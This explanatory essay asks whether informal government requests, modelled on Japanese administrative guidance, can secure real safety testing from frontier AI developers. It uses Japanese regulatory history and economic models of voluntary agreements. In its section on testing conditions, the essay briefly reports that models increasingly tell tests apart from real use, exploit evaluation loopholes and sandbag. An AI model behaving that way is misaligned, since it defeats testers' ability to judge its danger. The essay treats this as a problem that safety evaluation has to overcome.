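# Whether informal administrative guidance can secure real safety testing from frontier AI developers

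## What administrative guidance is and what counts as real safety testing

Administrative guidance (*gyosei shido* in Japanese) is a government agency's request that a company do something the agency lacks the legal power to order, or prefers not to order. Japanese ministries have steered oil companies, broadcasters and carmakers in this way. Governments now similarly ask the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for safety tests, above all in the United States since 2026. Such a request may produce a thorough test or a token one. Telling the two apart requires a clear idea of what guidance is and what a test must do to be useful.

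### The legal definition

Japan wrote the practice of administrative guidance into statute in 1993. Article 2(6) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in the government's English version from Japanese Law Translation, defines it as guidance, recommendations, advice or other acts "seeking certain actions or inactions on the part of specified persons". The request must serve an administrative aim within the agency's own field, and it must not be a "disposition", which is an exercise of public authority. An adverse disposition, the kind that concerns companies most, directly imposes a duty on a named person or limits that person's rights.

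The wording of a statute does not always settle whether an official is using administrative guidance or a disposition. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *On the Enforcement of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1994), a notice to all ministries from the year the Act took effect, therefore gave officials a test: an act is a disposition if the recipient has a duty to do what the agency wants.

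*An Overview of Japanese Administrative Law* (Okitsu, 2025) gives the example of an illegal building. An agency that orders the owner to demolish it needs a statute authorising that kind of order, because the order imposes a duty. The agency can advise the owner to remove the building without such a statute, because an owner who complies does so by consent. The matter only has to fall within the "duties and functions" that the law gives the agency (Nakagawa, 1998, *Administrative Guidance*).

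This leaves a good deal of room. An agency can use guidance to pursue goals that the legislature never adopted, and Nakagawa illustrates how with a landfill. The national law sets technical standards for the site. A local government worried about its drinking water may not pass a stricter rule of its own, so it asks the applicant to install better equipment than the law requires, or to pay into a clean-up fund. The applicant is free to refuse. But where neighbours oppose a site, Nakagawa adds, officials might hold back the permit until the applicant comes to terms with them. Whatever an agency can give or withhold elsewhere, so that refusing its request becomes costly, is its leverage. (Both the 1993 Act and the courts limit its use.)

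Guidance begins when an official makes a request of a particular company, so it differs from a published general guideline, which is addressed to no one in particular. When an agency plans to make the same request of many firms, Article 36 requires it, as a rule, to set out the common content beforehand and publish it. The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' *Guidelines for Guidance, Advice, Recommendations and Publication* does this for food companies. The ministry will *advise* a company when it merely suspects that the company is neglecting its duty to make certain efforts, and *guide* it when it has reasonable grounds to think so, such as contracts or order forms.

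### One instance, from the leak to the reply

LY Corporation, the Tokyo company that owns the messaging app Line, had outsourced the running of its computer systems to Naver Cloud, part of the South Korean group Naver. In 2023 malware infected a subcontractor of Naver Cloud. Intruders got from Naver Cloud's systems into LY's and reached users' private communications.

LY reported the leak to the communications ministry. The ministry then collected further reports under the Telecommunications Business Act and concluded from them that LY's security and its supervision of contractors were inadequate. On 5 March 2024 it sent the company written guidance, announced as *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of secrecy of communications and Cyber Security* (2024). It asked LY to overhaul its security, its control of contractors, and security governance across the whole group, including the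 parent company. It also asked LY to support its users and report back. The request about the parent was delicate because Naver owned half of the holding company that held 64.5% of LY, and according to The Japan Times (2024) the ministry wanted LY to review that capital relationship.

LY Corporation (2024) replied on 1 April with a report and opened a public web page on its progress. The ministry was not satisfied and sent a second request on 16 April, *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Rigorous Protection of Secrecy of Communications and Cybersecurity* (2024), asking LY to move faster. In its letter to the company's president, the ministry wrote that LY had introduced two-factor authentication, but that many other measures existed only as plans and full separation of its network from Naver's was more than two years away.

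In its next report, on 1 July, LY promised to complete the separation by March 2026, nine months earlier than planned, according to The Asia Business Daily. It offered no change in ownership. SoftBank and Naver, the two owners of the holding company, had told LY that a change was difficult in the short term. LY filed two more reports that year.

The ministry got the company to set an earlier date for the engineering work without ordering it to, but got no early movement on the request that required two powerful shareholders to rearrange their holdings. Even on the engineering work, the company had only promised to separate the network sooner and had not yet done it. Still, officials could call the first reply inadequate, partly because the law let them collect reports about the leak before they asked for any changes. An agency without that power has to take the company's word or rely on it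 to provide the facts voluntarily.

Regulators sometimes use guidance even when they have formal powers. In July 2026 the ministry wrote to LY again, in *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of Specified User Information* (2026), after a games company working with LY had passed about eight million items of user data to an analytics firm over some four years. This time the ministry found a violation of the Telecommunications Business Act, but it still responded with guidance. Nakagawa cites research on fire prevention, water protection and industrial waste in which regulators issued orders only against exceptionally serious offences and otherwise kept trying to persuade offenders, almost indefinitely. Some of the researchers judged the results unsatisfactory. That research dates from the 1990s or earlier and covers only certain fields, but it suggests that a regulator can keep asking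 for compliance without getting much of it.

### From post-war ministries to AI testing

In the first years after 1945, Japanese ministries held wide formal powers over foreign currency and imports. Those powers shrank as the country opened its trade in the 1960s, and ministries relied more on requests. "Administrative guidance" had been bureaucratic jargon until then. According to Nakagawa, the press made the term famous in the 1960s and 1970s, especially during the 1973 oil crisis, when the Ministry of International Trade and Industry informally directed the major oil companies on prices and production. Also in the 1970s, the posts ministry asked broadcasters to shorten their hours to save energy. In the 1980s, the trade ministry asked carmakers to restrain their exports. In each case, the ministry knew the industry well, and asking was quicker than legislating.

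Informal guidance appeals to governments worried about AI for the same reasons. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Officials can send a request at once, and only a few companies need to receive it. Japan is therefore a good comparison, up to a point. But a Japanese ministry often controlled permits or other benefits that a firm would need again, whereas a government AI tester may hold nothing that a developer wants. Officials also know what they want done when they ask a company to cut production or separate a network, but when they ask for a safety test, they want help finding out something that perhaps nobody knows yet,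 including the company.

### Frontier developers and their tests

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working software. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near that level.

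A model evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable or what effects it may have. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which the model is scored. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave, for instance by persuading it to explain how to make a poison after it has refused. An uplift study measures how much the model adds to a person's abilities. For example, if 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory planning task with the model's help, and only 10 of another 100 complete it with an ordinary internet search, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Such a study takes much longer than a benchmark, but it comes closer to measuring what a government cares about, which is what a malicious person could do only with the model's help.

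Pre-release testing means that a government body or another outsider evaluates a model before it is generally available. The timing matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, repairs after release are disruptive and the measures available then have limited effect. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot get it back.

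### Six conditions for real testing

Nominal compliance means following a request in form while leaving out what would make it effective, as when a company agrees to a test but reveals little. Real safety testing means testing that meets all six conditions below. The examples are invented.

| Condition | A test that meets it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testers get enough access and time | Testers have the final model for six weeks, including a version with its safeguards switched off | Testers get an ordinary user account three days before launch |
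| 2. Testers are independent of the developer | A publicly funded laboratory chooses the tasks and writes the findings | A contractor paid by the developer uses the developer's tasks and lets it edit the findings |
| 3. The model can fail | Both sides agree beforehand how much help to a novice poison-maker counts as a fail | Testers "explore" the model, and no result would count as a fail |
| 4. Failing changes what the developer does | The developer delays release until new safeguards pass a second test | The developer thanks the testers and releases the model on the planned day |
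| 5. Someone outside can check that it happened | The testers publish the date, the model version and the result | The developer announces that "government experts" have seen the model, and nobody confirms it |
| 6. It covers every developer that matters | Every company with a model of that ability submits it | One company declines and releases an equally able model untested |

The first four conditions determine whether a single test works. Only the two parties can know whether it did unless there is outside checking, and the danger may still come from an untested company if coverage is incomplete.

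Access is the easiest thing to negotiate. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside red teams can bring their own insights but often have too little access. Time is short because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues also report that risk assessments are "often considered" more likely to find problems when they include independent review, which describes opinion rather than a measured effect. Independence from the developer is also not enough, because a government that regards its AI industry as a strategic asset may have its own reasons to want a favorable result. Putting testers on the public payroll does not prevent regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees more than the public.

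A dangerous model can reach the pass mark on a safety test if its behaviour distorts the result. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model may also perform below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. To get a meaningful result, testers also have to look for these behaviours, which takes more access than a simple benchmark requires.

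There is evidence that test results can change what developers do. In 2025 several companies voluntarily released new models with extra safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. But twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, typically promising particular precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. The companies' own rules may therefore explain the extra safeguards, which makes the episode weak evidence of what a government request would achieve.

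Outsiders could follow the Line affair fairly well, whereas they have little view of how AI companies find and manage risks. The Japanese ministry published its requests and LY published its progress, so the public could learn that the ownership question remained unresolved. AI testers cannot be quite as open, because a full account of how a model helps to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. It is much safer to publish the date, the version tested and the overall result.

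Which developers "matter" depends on the danger. For biological weapons, every company whose model could give serious help matters, wherever it is based. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that 64.5% of the notable models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Not all of those were frontier models, but a request from Washington would clearly leave gaps even if every American company honoured it. Those gaps also put pressure on the companies that take part, because a developer that submits its model while a rival does not is delayed alone, and has every reason to ask for a shorter and easier test next time.

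## Theories of why firms follow requests that have no legal force

Companies readily follow government requests that they profit from, but it is harder to explain why a company would comply when it loses by doing so, as a developer might if its rival skips the safety test. Scholars of Japan have debated since the 1970s whether companies comply in such cases, and if so why. Economists who study pollution have a more precise answer, based on the threat of a law, that applies fairly well to safety testing.

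### Five explanations from Japan

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the best-known explanation in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Johnson argued that able officials steered the economy, and that firms followed them because the ministry controlled things firms needed, above all the foreign currency required to import raw materials. Johnson called the law behind these controls "the single most important instrument of industrial guidance and control" that the ministry ever had. If this explanation is right, a company should comply with a request that hurts it only while the ministry can hurt it more in some other way, but the ministry lost that power quickly. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, cite figures showing that 44% of imports by volume entered Japan without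 restriction in 1960, and 92% in 1963.

According to *Authority with Power*, David Johnson's 1993 review of *Authority without Power* (1991) by the law professor John Haley, Haley argues that Japanese officials may intervene in almost any business matter but have few means of forcing a company to obey. They therefore compromise and bargain until it consents, which gives companies a good deal of leverage over them. Haley saw guidance as a second-best substitute for "express statutory authority", according to the reference work Country Studies. Richard Samuels reached a similar view in *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987), writing that the bureaucracy "does not dominate, it negotiates". Michael Young (1984) studied land-use disputes and described guidance as a way for government to encourage the parties to settle by consent.

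On the bargaining view, a company that stands to lose from a request will comply with a softened version of it. The Line affair seemed to fit this pattern, since the company brought its engineering work forward but did not change its ownership. A developer facing a safety test would similarly agree to cooperate, then negotiate over how long the testers get, what they may see and what they may publish.

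David Johnson's review questioned Haley's contrast between Japan and other countries, arguing that Haley understated the power of Japanese officials and overstated the importance of law and power in the United States. This criticism makes the theory more useful here because it suggests that American officials also get much of what they want by bargaining. Japan has also changed since Haley described it. Taylor (2009), in *Japanese Commercial Transactions and Sanctions Revisited*, describes how one Japanese bank took another to court in 2004, within days of the collapse of their merger talks, and argues that Haley's idea of "law without sanctions" needs rethinking. Officials may find it harder to get consent from companies that readily turn to lawyers.

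*Privatized Regulation* (Upham 1996) argues that Japan was distinctive because its agencies often handed their powers to the industry itself and ratified whatever it decided, a point Upham thought the debate over strong and weak ministries had missed. When a chain wanted to open a large shop, for example, it bargained with local shopkeepers, and the ministry's own criteria played no part. Firms went along because the usual result was a cartel, an agreement to limit competition, which kept weak members in business and brought extra profits to efficient ones. A member that lost money by following one request therefore recovered it through the cartel. Consumers were not compensated for their losses, and Japanese law gave them almost no way to sue. The only firms with a reason to refuse were those that expected to earn more outside the cartel, and Upham found several.

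Upham also found that guidance failed when officials asked individual firms in a hostile industry to make sacrifices. A safety test is closer to that kind of request, since it costs the developer money and brings in no shared profit. Large developers might still welcome a testing scheme if it burdened their small rivals more. But if Upham is right about how such schemes work, the large developers would write the terms, and the test would not be independent.

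In *Japan's Political Marketplace* (1993), J. Mark Ramseyer and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argued that officials acted as agents of the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan almost continuously since 1955. A company that loses by complying would then ask whether the party supports the request. Refusing is dangerous if it does; otherwise, the company can complain to a friendly politician and wait. Ginsburg, in *Dismantling the “Developmental State”?*, points out that this theory is hard to test because much of the evidence for rule by officials fits rule by politicians just as well. A pro-business party and a pro-business ministry would ask for many of the same things, so the two explanations can be distinguished only where officials and the party disagree. Upham describes one such case, in which town governments pressed property developers for contributions, the ruling party opposed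 them, and the towns eventually lost.

Miwa and Ramseyer are the most sceptical. They assume that few firms follow an unprofitable instruction except under duress, and they find that a ministry had very little to reward or punish firms with. The government's development bank did make cheap loans, and more than a third of its lending between 1961 and 1970 went to ocean shipping. But the fastest-growing shipping firm, Sanko Steamship, had stopped taking government loans in the 1950s to avoid the controls that came with them. Its market value still rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973. Miwa and Ramseyer also argue that a ministry with no law behind its request cannot credibly threaten to turn the request into an order. In their view, firms that would lose by complying ignore the request, and the compliance that impressed foreign observers came from firms that already wanted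 to do what was asked.

This is a strong argument, but it rests partly on an assumption about motives and partly on the rarity of punishment. Punishment may have been rare because the ministry was too weak to punish anyone, or because firms believed its threats so completely that it never had to. Miwa and Ramseyer have to rule out the second explanation by examining particular disputes. The most famous of these was between the ministry and a steelmaker in 1965, and other scholars interpret it the opposite way.

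Chalmers Johnson disagrees with Miwa and Ramseyer over how much Japanese ministries could give firms or withhold from them, but their accounts are closer than they seem. In both, a firm that loses by complying does so only when refusing would leave it even worse off, and this condition can be stated explicitly.

### The threat of a law

Pollution regulators often ask an industry to clean up voluntarily and signal that a law may follow if it does not. Segerson and Miceli modelled this in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), followed by a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over how much the firm will clean up, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. The firm therefore compares the certain cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by its probability.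 If a law would cost the firm $100 million and has a 30% chance of being imposed, the firm will accept an agreement that costs up to $30 million. At 80%, that limit rises to $80 million, so a more credible threat allows a stricter agreement.

Segerson and Miceli show that when there is only one firm, some agreement always exists that leaves both sides better off. The agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely, and if a law is likely enough, the agreement may, but need not, reach the level that is best for society. Because even a weak threat of a law produces an agreement, a company's signature alone doesn't show how much it has agreed to do.

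Some evidence suggests that firms respond to threats. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the owners of 46 old power plants for breaking the rules on modifying them. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) estimated each plant's risk of being sued from past emissions and investments. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose estimated risk was one standard deviation higher. The EPA was threatening to enforce an existing law, which is easier to believe than a threat to pass a new one. Even so, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of the field, cites several scholars who think voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat.

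A firm can also sign an agreement and break it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, built a model around this possibility, because almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding and the regulator's only remedy is to go back to the legislature. The firm keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here C(B) is the cost to the firm of doing what it promised, C(L) is the cost of obeying the law that would follow a breach, and x(L) is what the firm would spend on lobbying to soften that law. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to later costs relative to present ones. If the law would cost 80 and the lobbying 20, a patient firm with a δ of 0.9 keeps a promise that costs up to 90. An impatient firm with a δ of 0.4 breaks any promise that costs more than 40. It may still sign such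 a promise to delay the law, with no intention of keeping it.

In Glachant's model, such an agreement never reaches the level that is best for society. Whether it does better than a law depends on how easily lobbyists sway the legislature and how patient the firms are. A legislature that resists lobbying would pass a strict law, which is a reason to legislate, but the prospect of that law also makes firms keep their promises. If firms are patient, this second effect can be strong enough to make the agreement better than the law. With impatient firms, the agreement is better only where lobbying would have greatly weakened the law.

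Frontier developers are probably nearer the impatient end. A few months' lead in the market can matter a great deal to them, and a law that might arrive in two years would apply to models they have not yet built.

### Agreeing to a test and being tested

In Glachant's model, the regulator can see whether the firm has kept its promise, but a government that asks for a safety test often cannot, because a thorough test and a token one may look much the same from outside. An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows how much this matters.

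Real testing costs a developer 50 in staff time, delay and repairs. If the developer refuses, there is a 0.5 chance that it will lose 200, say in government contracts, so refusing costs it 100 on average. It therefore agrees to testing. But it can also go through the motions. Nominal testing costs only 5, plus the chance d that somebody catches it, times 200. Real testing is the cheaper choice only if

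50 < 5 + 200d

which means that d must exceed 0.225. If the government would notice a token test only one time in ten, nominal testing costs 25 on average, half as much as the real thing.

Suppose the government puts more pressure on developers that refuse, raising their chance of losing 200 from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected loss from refusing rises to 180, which gives the developer a stronger reason to sign. Its choice between a real and a nominal test does not change, because the inequality does not include the loss from refusing. The government secures a real test through inspection, not through more pressure to sign.

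The table shows what the developer does as the two probabilities vary.

| Chance that a refuser loses 200 | Chance of catching a nominal test (d) | Cost of refusing | Cost of real testing | Cost of nominal testing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 25 | Nominal test |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 65 | Real test |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 25 | Nominal test |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 40 | 50 | 65 | Refusal |

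The last row poses a problem for a government with little leverage. Developers withdraw if the government inspects properly. They all sign if it doesn't, but then the tests are worth little. An official who has to report on participation will be tempted to forgo proper inspection to keep developers signed up.

Inspection deters cheating only if developers caught cheating can be penalized. The example assumes that a developer caught cheating always loses 200. If it lost that amount only half the time, as a refuser does, d would have to exceed 0.45.

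Voluntary environmental programmes offer a rough check on this reasoning. An article in Resources (2007) draws on case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Larger incentives, such as tax relief, greatly increased participation, and some schemes enrolled nearly every eligible firm. Incentives had much less effect on results. The energy and climate schemes reduced emissions by less than 10%, and typically by about 5%, with only a small difference between strong and weak incentives. This is consistent with the idea that leverage mainly gets firms to sign up. Denmark's scheme also required firms to complete verified energy audits and to repay their tax rebate if they broke the agreement, but its estimated effect was still only 2% to 8%. This is probably because the scheme asked only for measures that met a set payback test, and inspection can only hold firms to what they agreed to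 do.

### A race between rivals

The developer in the example had no competitors. Suppose it now has one rival, and a company that delays its release alone loses customers worth 60 to the other. If the rival skips the real test, a real test costs the developer 110 and refusing costs 100, so it will not take a real test however good the inspectors are. It will choose a nominal test if d, the chance of catching a cheat, is below 0.475 and refuse if d is higher. To make real testing the cheapest choice again, the government would have to raise the chance of punishing a refuser above 0.55 and d above 0.525.

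The problem remains even if the rival takes a real test too. The company's real test then costs 50 again, because it is no longer delayed alone, but a shortcut would win it 60 from the delayed rival. The temptation is therefore as large as before, and both thresholds are unchanged. With a 0.5 chance of punishment for refusing and a d of 0.3, which was enough for a single developer, both companies end up with nominal tests that cost them 65 each. Real tests would have cost them 50 each, but a company that took one alone would lose another 60 to its rival.

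Segerson and Miceli likewise find that with several firms, the hope of free-riding on others' efforts can prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000) presents a more hopeful model, in which the government threatens a whole industry with an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and a group of firms finds it worthwhile to take part even though others do nothing. That may be good enough for pollution, because one firm's extra cuts make up for another's inaction. It works badly for dangerous AI models, because testing one company's model thoroughly does not make an untested one safer.

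Real agencies and companies also deal with each other repeatedly. Upham notes that a national ministry has countless later occasions to punish a national firm, and economists have explained *amakudari*, the movement of retired officials into company posts, as part of such a long-running exchange. Repeated dealings make cheating riskier if the agency eventually finds out, but they also give the agency reasons to overlook a poor test from a company whose help it will need again.

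### Would the firm have done it anyway?

These theories assume that someone can tell when a request has worked. If a government asks for safety tests and a developer runs them, the developer might have run the same tests anyway, because it worries about lawsuits, wants to sell to cautious customers or fears the harm its model could do. Measuring the request's effect requires knowing what the developer would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

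*Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, by Böhringer and Frondel, shows how easily a voluntary commitment can get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. In 1995 German industry declared that by 2005 it would reduce its carbon dioxide emissions by "up to 20%" from their 1987 level. Progress was monitored regularly, but the words "up to" made the promise nearly empty, and factories tend to become more efficient every year regardless. A fairer test extends the earlier trend and asks whether the firms did better than that. Böhringer and Frondel could find enough data for only one industry, cement, and there the fuel used per unit of output did not depart significantly from the old trend. Even this comparison is shaky, because the data were poor and different ways of extending a trend can give different answers. The paper, subtitled "Monitoring is Not Enough!", recommends hard bargaining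 over the target before monitoring begins.

Other rules can also make it hard to tell whether a request worked. In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, first by a third and then by half. Releases fell by more than half, and several studies gave the programme some of the credit. But an international treaty was already restricting two of the chemicals. According to Resources, a later study that excluded those two found that taking part had led to higher emissions.

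It is even harder to tell whether guidance worked with frontier AI, because there are few companies to compare and they release new models so often that the trend in testing before a government's request is unclear. A developer may also only be following its own rules, as with the extra safeguards of 2025. A published test report or a signed agreement is therefore weak evidence that guidance worked. Stronger evidence would be a developer giving government testers access that it had refused to other outsiders, or holding back a model that its own rules would have let it release. The clearest evidence comes from firms that openly refused, because their refusal shows that the request asked for something they did not want to do.

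## Disputes and court cases in which Japanese firms refused guidance

Japanese companies rarely refused guidance in public. When one did, officials had to reveal what they could do in response. Some of these disputes ended in court, where judges had to decide how much pressure an agency may apply.

### Sumitomo Metals and the coking coal

Demand for steel fell early in 1965, and Japan's six largest producers agreed to cut output. On 12 July their presidents set production for July to September at 90% of the rate from the previous October through March. Miwa and Ramseyer, who reconstructed the dispute from newspapers of the time, found that the companies then asked MITI to endorse the cuts. A private agreement would have bound nobody and might have been a crime under antitrust law. The companies hoped a ministry request would solve both problems.

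Sumitomo Metals cooperated reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted exports excluded from the quota. A Japanese study of the company's growth, *1950年代住友金属工業の鋳鋼一貫企業化過程*, traces the clash to Sumitomo's fast-rising share of output and to sharper competition among the big steelmakers. In November, having won no concession, Sumitomo announced it would stop cooperating. MITI told it to cut production anyway. On 19 November Vice-Minister Shigeru Sahashi announced that the ministry would use its import controls to limit the company's coking coal, which blast furnaces need, and Sumitomo threatened to sue.

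MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it looked. Sumitomo held two months' supply in reserve and wanted to produce about 10% more than its quota. If MITI allowed only enough coal for the quota, the reserve would cover the extra production for about twenty months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut the allocation by a third, and Sumitomo said it would then import pig iron, which needed no permit. MITI never cut the allocation below what the quota required.

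The two sides settled in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for October to December by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry did not count the exports and deducted only the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next allocation. By August demand had recovered, and Sumitomo's president said of any further cuts, "We have no intention of complying." MITI ended the restrictions within days.

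Upham gave the opposite account in a 1987 book, *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan*, in which the other steelmakers treated Sumitomo as a pariah and its president had to visit each of them to promise future cooperation. Upham later added that Sumitomo, which had prided itself on being the only steel company without a former MITI official on its payroll, hired one immediately after the threat. This suggests that the company was worried about its future relations with the ministry. But the tonnages support Miwa and Ramseyer's account, because Sumitomo got the export exemption it had wanted from the start and gave back only what it had overproduced for the home market. MITI never carried out its threat over coal, so it is unknown whether it would have worked.

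MITI was also enforcing a deal that five of the six companies wanted, not a plan of its own. Around the same time, the oil refiner Idemitsu rejected production limits set by its trade association, and the association asked MITI to make Idemitsu comply. MITI pleaded and negotiated but made no threats, and by September 1966 it had dropped the limits.

### Lions Oil

Taiji Sato, the founder of Lions Oil, ran a chain of independent filling stations and wanted cheaper gasoline than the domestic refiners would sell him. Importing gasoline was legal and required only notifying MITI, but the refiners had an understanding that kept foreign gasoline out and Japanese prices well above the world level. Upham relates that when Sato filed his papers on 3 December 1984, the MITI official objected that imports would undermine the national policy of protecting domestic refineries and keeping kerosene cheap.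 Sato replied that he had a legal right to register and would leave national policy to others. Three days later he told the press that he was importing 3,000 kilolitres and would sell them at 10% below the going price.

The tanker reached Kobe on 28 December, with customs clearance due on 7 January. On 4 January the manager of Sato's bank, Jonan Credit Bank, told him in tears that it could not finance a company that did not follow national policy. The Ministry of Finance had apparently advised banks against such loans. Without credit, Sato could not pay the customs duties. He went to MITI, signed a promise not to import gasoline, and asked the ministry to find a buyer for the cargo. Nippon Oil, whose president chaired the refiners' association, bought the gasoline under the label of naphtha so that the policy would not be formally broken.

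Sato soon found new lenders, including a foreign bank, but could not find another supplier. The Singapore company that had sold him the first cargo had a profitable naphtha trade with Japan and refused a second contract. A Philippine deal collapsed after the Japanese government threatened to delay foreign aid, and a Chinese cargo never arrived.

Upham's account draws on Sato's memoir, *I Was Butchered by MITI*, which is not a neutral source, and MITI officials said privately that Sato had only wanted the refiners to buy him off. The public record shows that in 1985 parliament passed a law that required a permit for gasoline imports and reserved the permits for companies with refineries in Japan. Upham infers that stopping the next importer informally would have meant openly bullying foreign banks and suppliers, which Japan could risk only once. Informal pressure had stopped one small company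 that depended on credit, but the government did not trust it to work again.

### The steel mill that stayed outside

Small steel mills melt scrap in electric furnaces, which they can switch on and off cheaply. From the early 1970s, MITI wanted these mills to stop expanding and to form ties with the big steelmakers. It arranged finance for mills that cut production, had its regional offices monitor the mills' output, and steered orders for foreign aid projects to suppliers that kept to the agreed prices. According to some reports, it also promised mills outside the cartel that they could build new capacity later if they joined. Three of the nine mills still outside the cartel accepted such an offer in 1977.

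By the late 1980s only Tokyo Steel was still holding out. The Iketani family ran it without debt and used the newest technology. When MITI was pressing mills to reduce capacity to raise prices, Tokyo Steel cut its prices. The industry offered it the chair of the trade association if it would cooperate. MITI and the big steelmakers also sought legal power to discipline outsiders, but never got it. The Fair Trade Commission (Japan's antitrust agency), most opposition parties and part of the ruling party opposed it, as did leaders of the construction industry, which bought the steel and had no reason to want higher prices. Being the last outsider became an advantage, because the cartel held prices up while Tokyo Steel sold as much as it liked.

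Tokyo Steel and Lions Oil both had the law on their side. But Sato of Lions Oil needed a loan within days and had no powerful friends, while the Iketanis of Tokyo Steel had no debts and had customers who wanted them to win.

### Where guidance held

Cement makers cooperated for years, although no law allowed MITI or the industry to keep out imports or punish a company that stopped cooperating. The industry had been in decline since the 1973 oil crisis, and MITI wanted to preserve it. Domestic cement cost on average 68% more than imported cement between 1986 and 1993, yet imports had only 1.2% of the market in 1992.

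The arrangement worked through private boycotts. Construction companies agreed to buy only from members of the cement association, and the members refused to supply anyone who bought imports. The association followed lorries carrying foreign cement to find the buyers, whom its members called "criminals" and tried to cut off. In December 1984 MITI made the tests for imported cement stricter. The new tests were slow and expensive, and because a semi-public body carried them out, they also revealed which companies used imports. Builders tolerated high cement prices because they had a cartel too, and charged their own customers more.

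MITI had somewhat more power over shops. Under the Large-Scale Retail Stores Law of 1973, a chain that planned a big store had to notify the ministry, which could recommend changes and then order them if the chain ignored the recommendation. From 1979 MITI accepted a notification only if the chain attached the local shopkeepers' agreement, a practice it later admitted was illegal. Notifications for the largest class of store fell from 576 in 1979 to 125 in 1983. Under the law, the process was supposed to take at most eight months, but negotiations commonly took seven or eight years. Upham found no case in which MITI issued an order.

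A chain that wanted a court to review the terms would have had to build its store in defiance of the recommendation and wait for an order, and it would probably then have lost. But few chains wanted to fight. The established ones accepted the limits because the limits also held back their competitors. "Any looser and rivals could come in", the president of a regional appliance chain said of the restrictions in 1988, while stricter ones would have stopped the company's own expansion. After the United States complained about the law, MITI announced in 1990 that it would accept every notification. The pace rose to more than a thousand new stores a year, so plenty of companies had evidently wanted to build.

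Upham calls the cases in which guidance failed "the entrepreneurial exception", because an entrepreneur expected to earn more by acting alone than from a share of the common gains. Upham concludes that a Japanese agency's requests may carry no more weight than an American agency's when there are no gains to share. For guidance to work, the gains also have to be large enough. Aluminium smelters had MITI's support too, but energy costs rose so steeply that domestic production fell by 97% between 1977 and 1987.

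The finding is based on a few industries, and Lions Oil fits it only partly, since Sato expected to earn more alone and still lost. An entrepreneur who refuses guidance also needs money that officials cannot cut off. Whether a frontier developer could refuse a safety test, as Tokyo Steel refused the cartel, would therefore depend on its investors, suppliers and customers as well as on the agency asking for the test.

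### What the courts allowed

During the oil crisis of 1973, oil companies agreed to raise prices and limit production, with MITI's consent. When prosecutors charged them with running an illegal cartel, the companies answered that they had only followed the ministry's directions. According to Nakagawa, the Supreme Court accepted on 24 February 1984 that this could be a defence, but only if the guidance itself was legally appropriate. The guidance had to address an emergency like the oil crisis, for which the ministry's statutory powers were not enough, and the ministry had to give it in an appropriate manner. The defence failed because the companies had gone further than the guidance by agreeing on exact prices within the range that MITI had indicated. As of 1998, Nakagawa knew of no case in which the defence had succeeded. AI developers that agreed among themselves to delay their models at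 a government's request could face a similar problem under competition law.

In the other leading cases, companies had refused to follow guidance. In 1972 a developer applied to build a block of flats in Tokyo's Shinagawa ward. Neighbours objected, and officials held back the building permit while they urged the two sides to negotiate. In March 1973 the developer asked a review board to rule on the delay. It received the permit about a month later, after settling with the neighbours, and sued for the cost of the delay. On 16 July 1985 the Supreme Court held that officials may delay a permit as long as a settlement remains possible and the applicant has not refused to cooperate. Once the applicant has refused clearly and sincerely, they must decide on the permit, unless the refusal would offend what Nakagawa translates as "the shared sense of societal justice". The appeal to the review board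 counted as a clear refusal, so Tokyo owed damages for the delay that followed.

Miwa and Ramseyer count this as a defeat for the officials, while Nakagawa stresses that the court expected the developer to try to cooperate first. Both are right. Officials could lawfully delay a permit for months if the applicant complained but never clearly refused the guidance, and damages paid years later would do little to help a company that needed the permit quickly.

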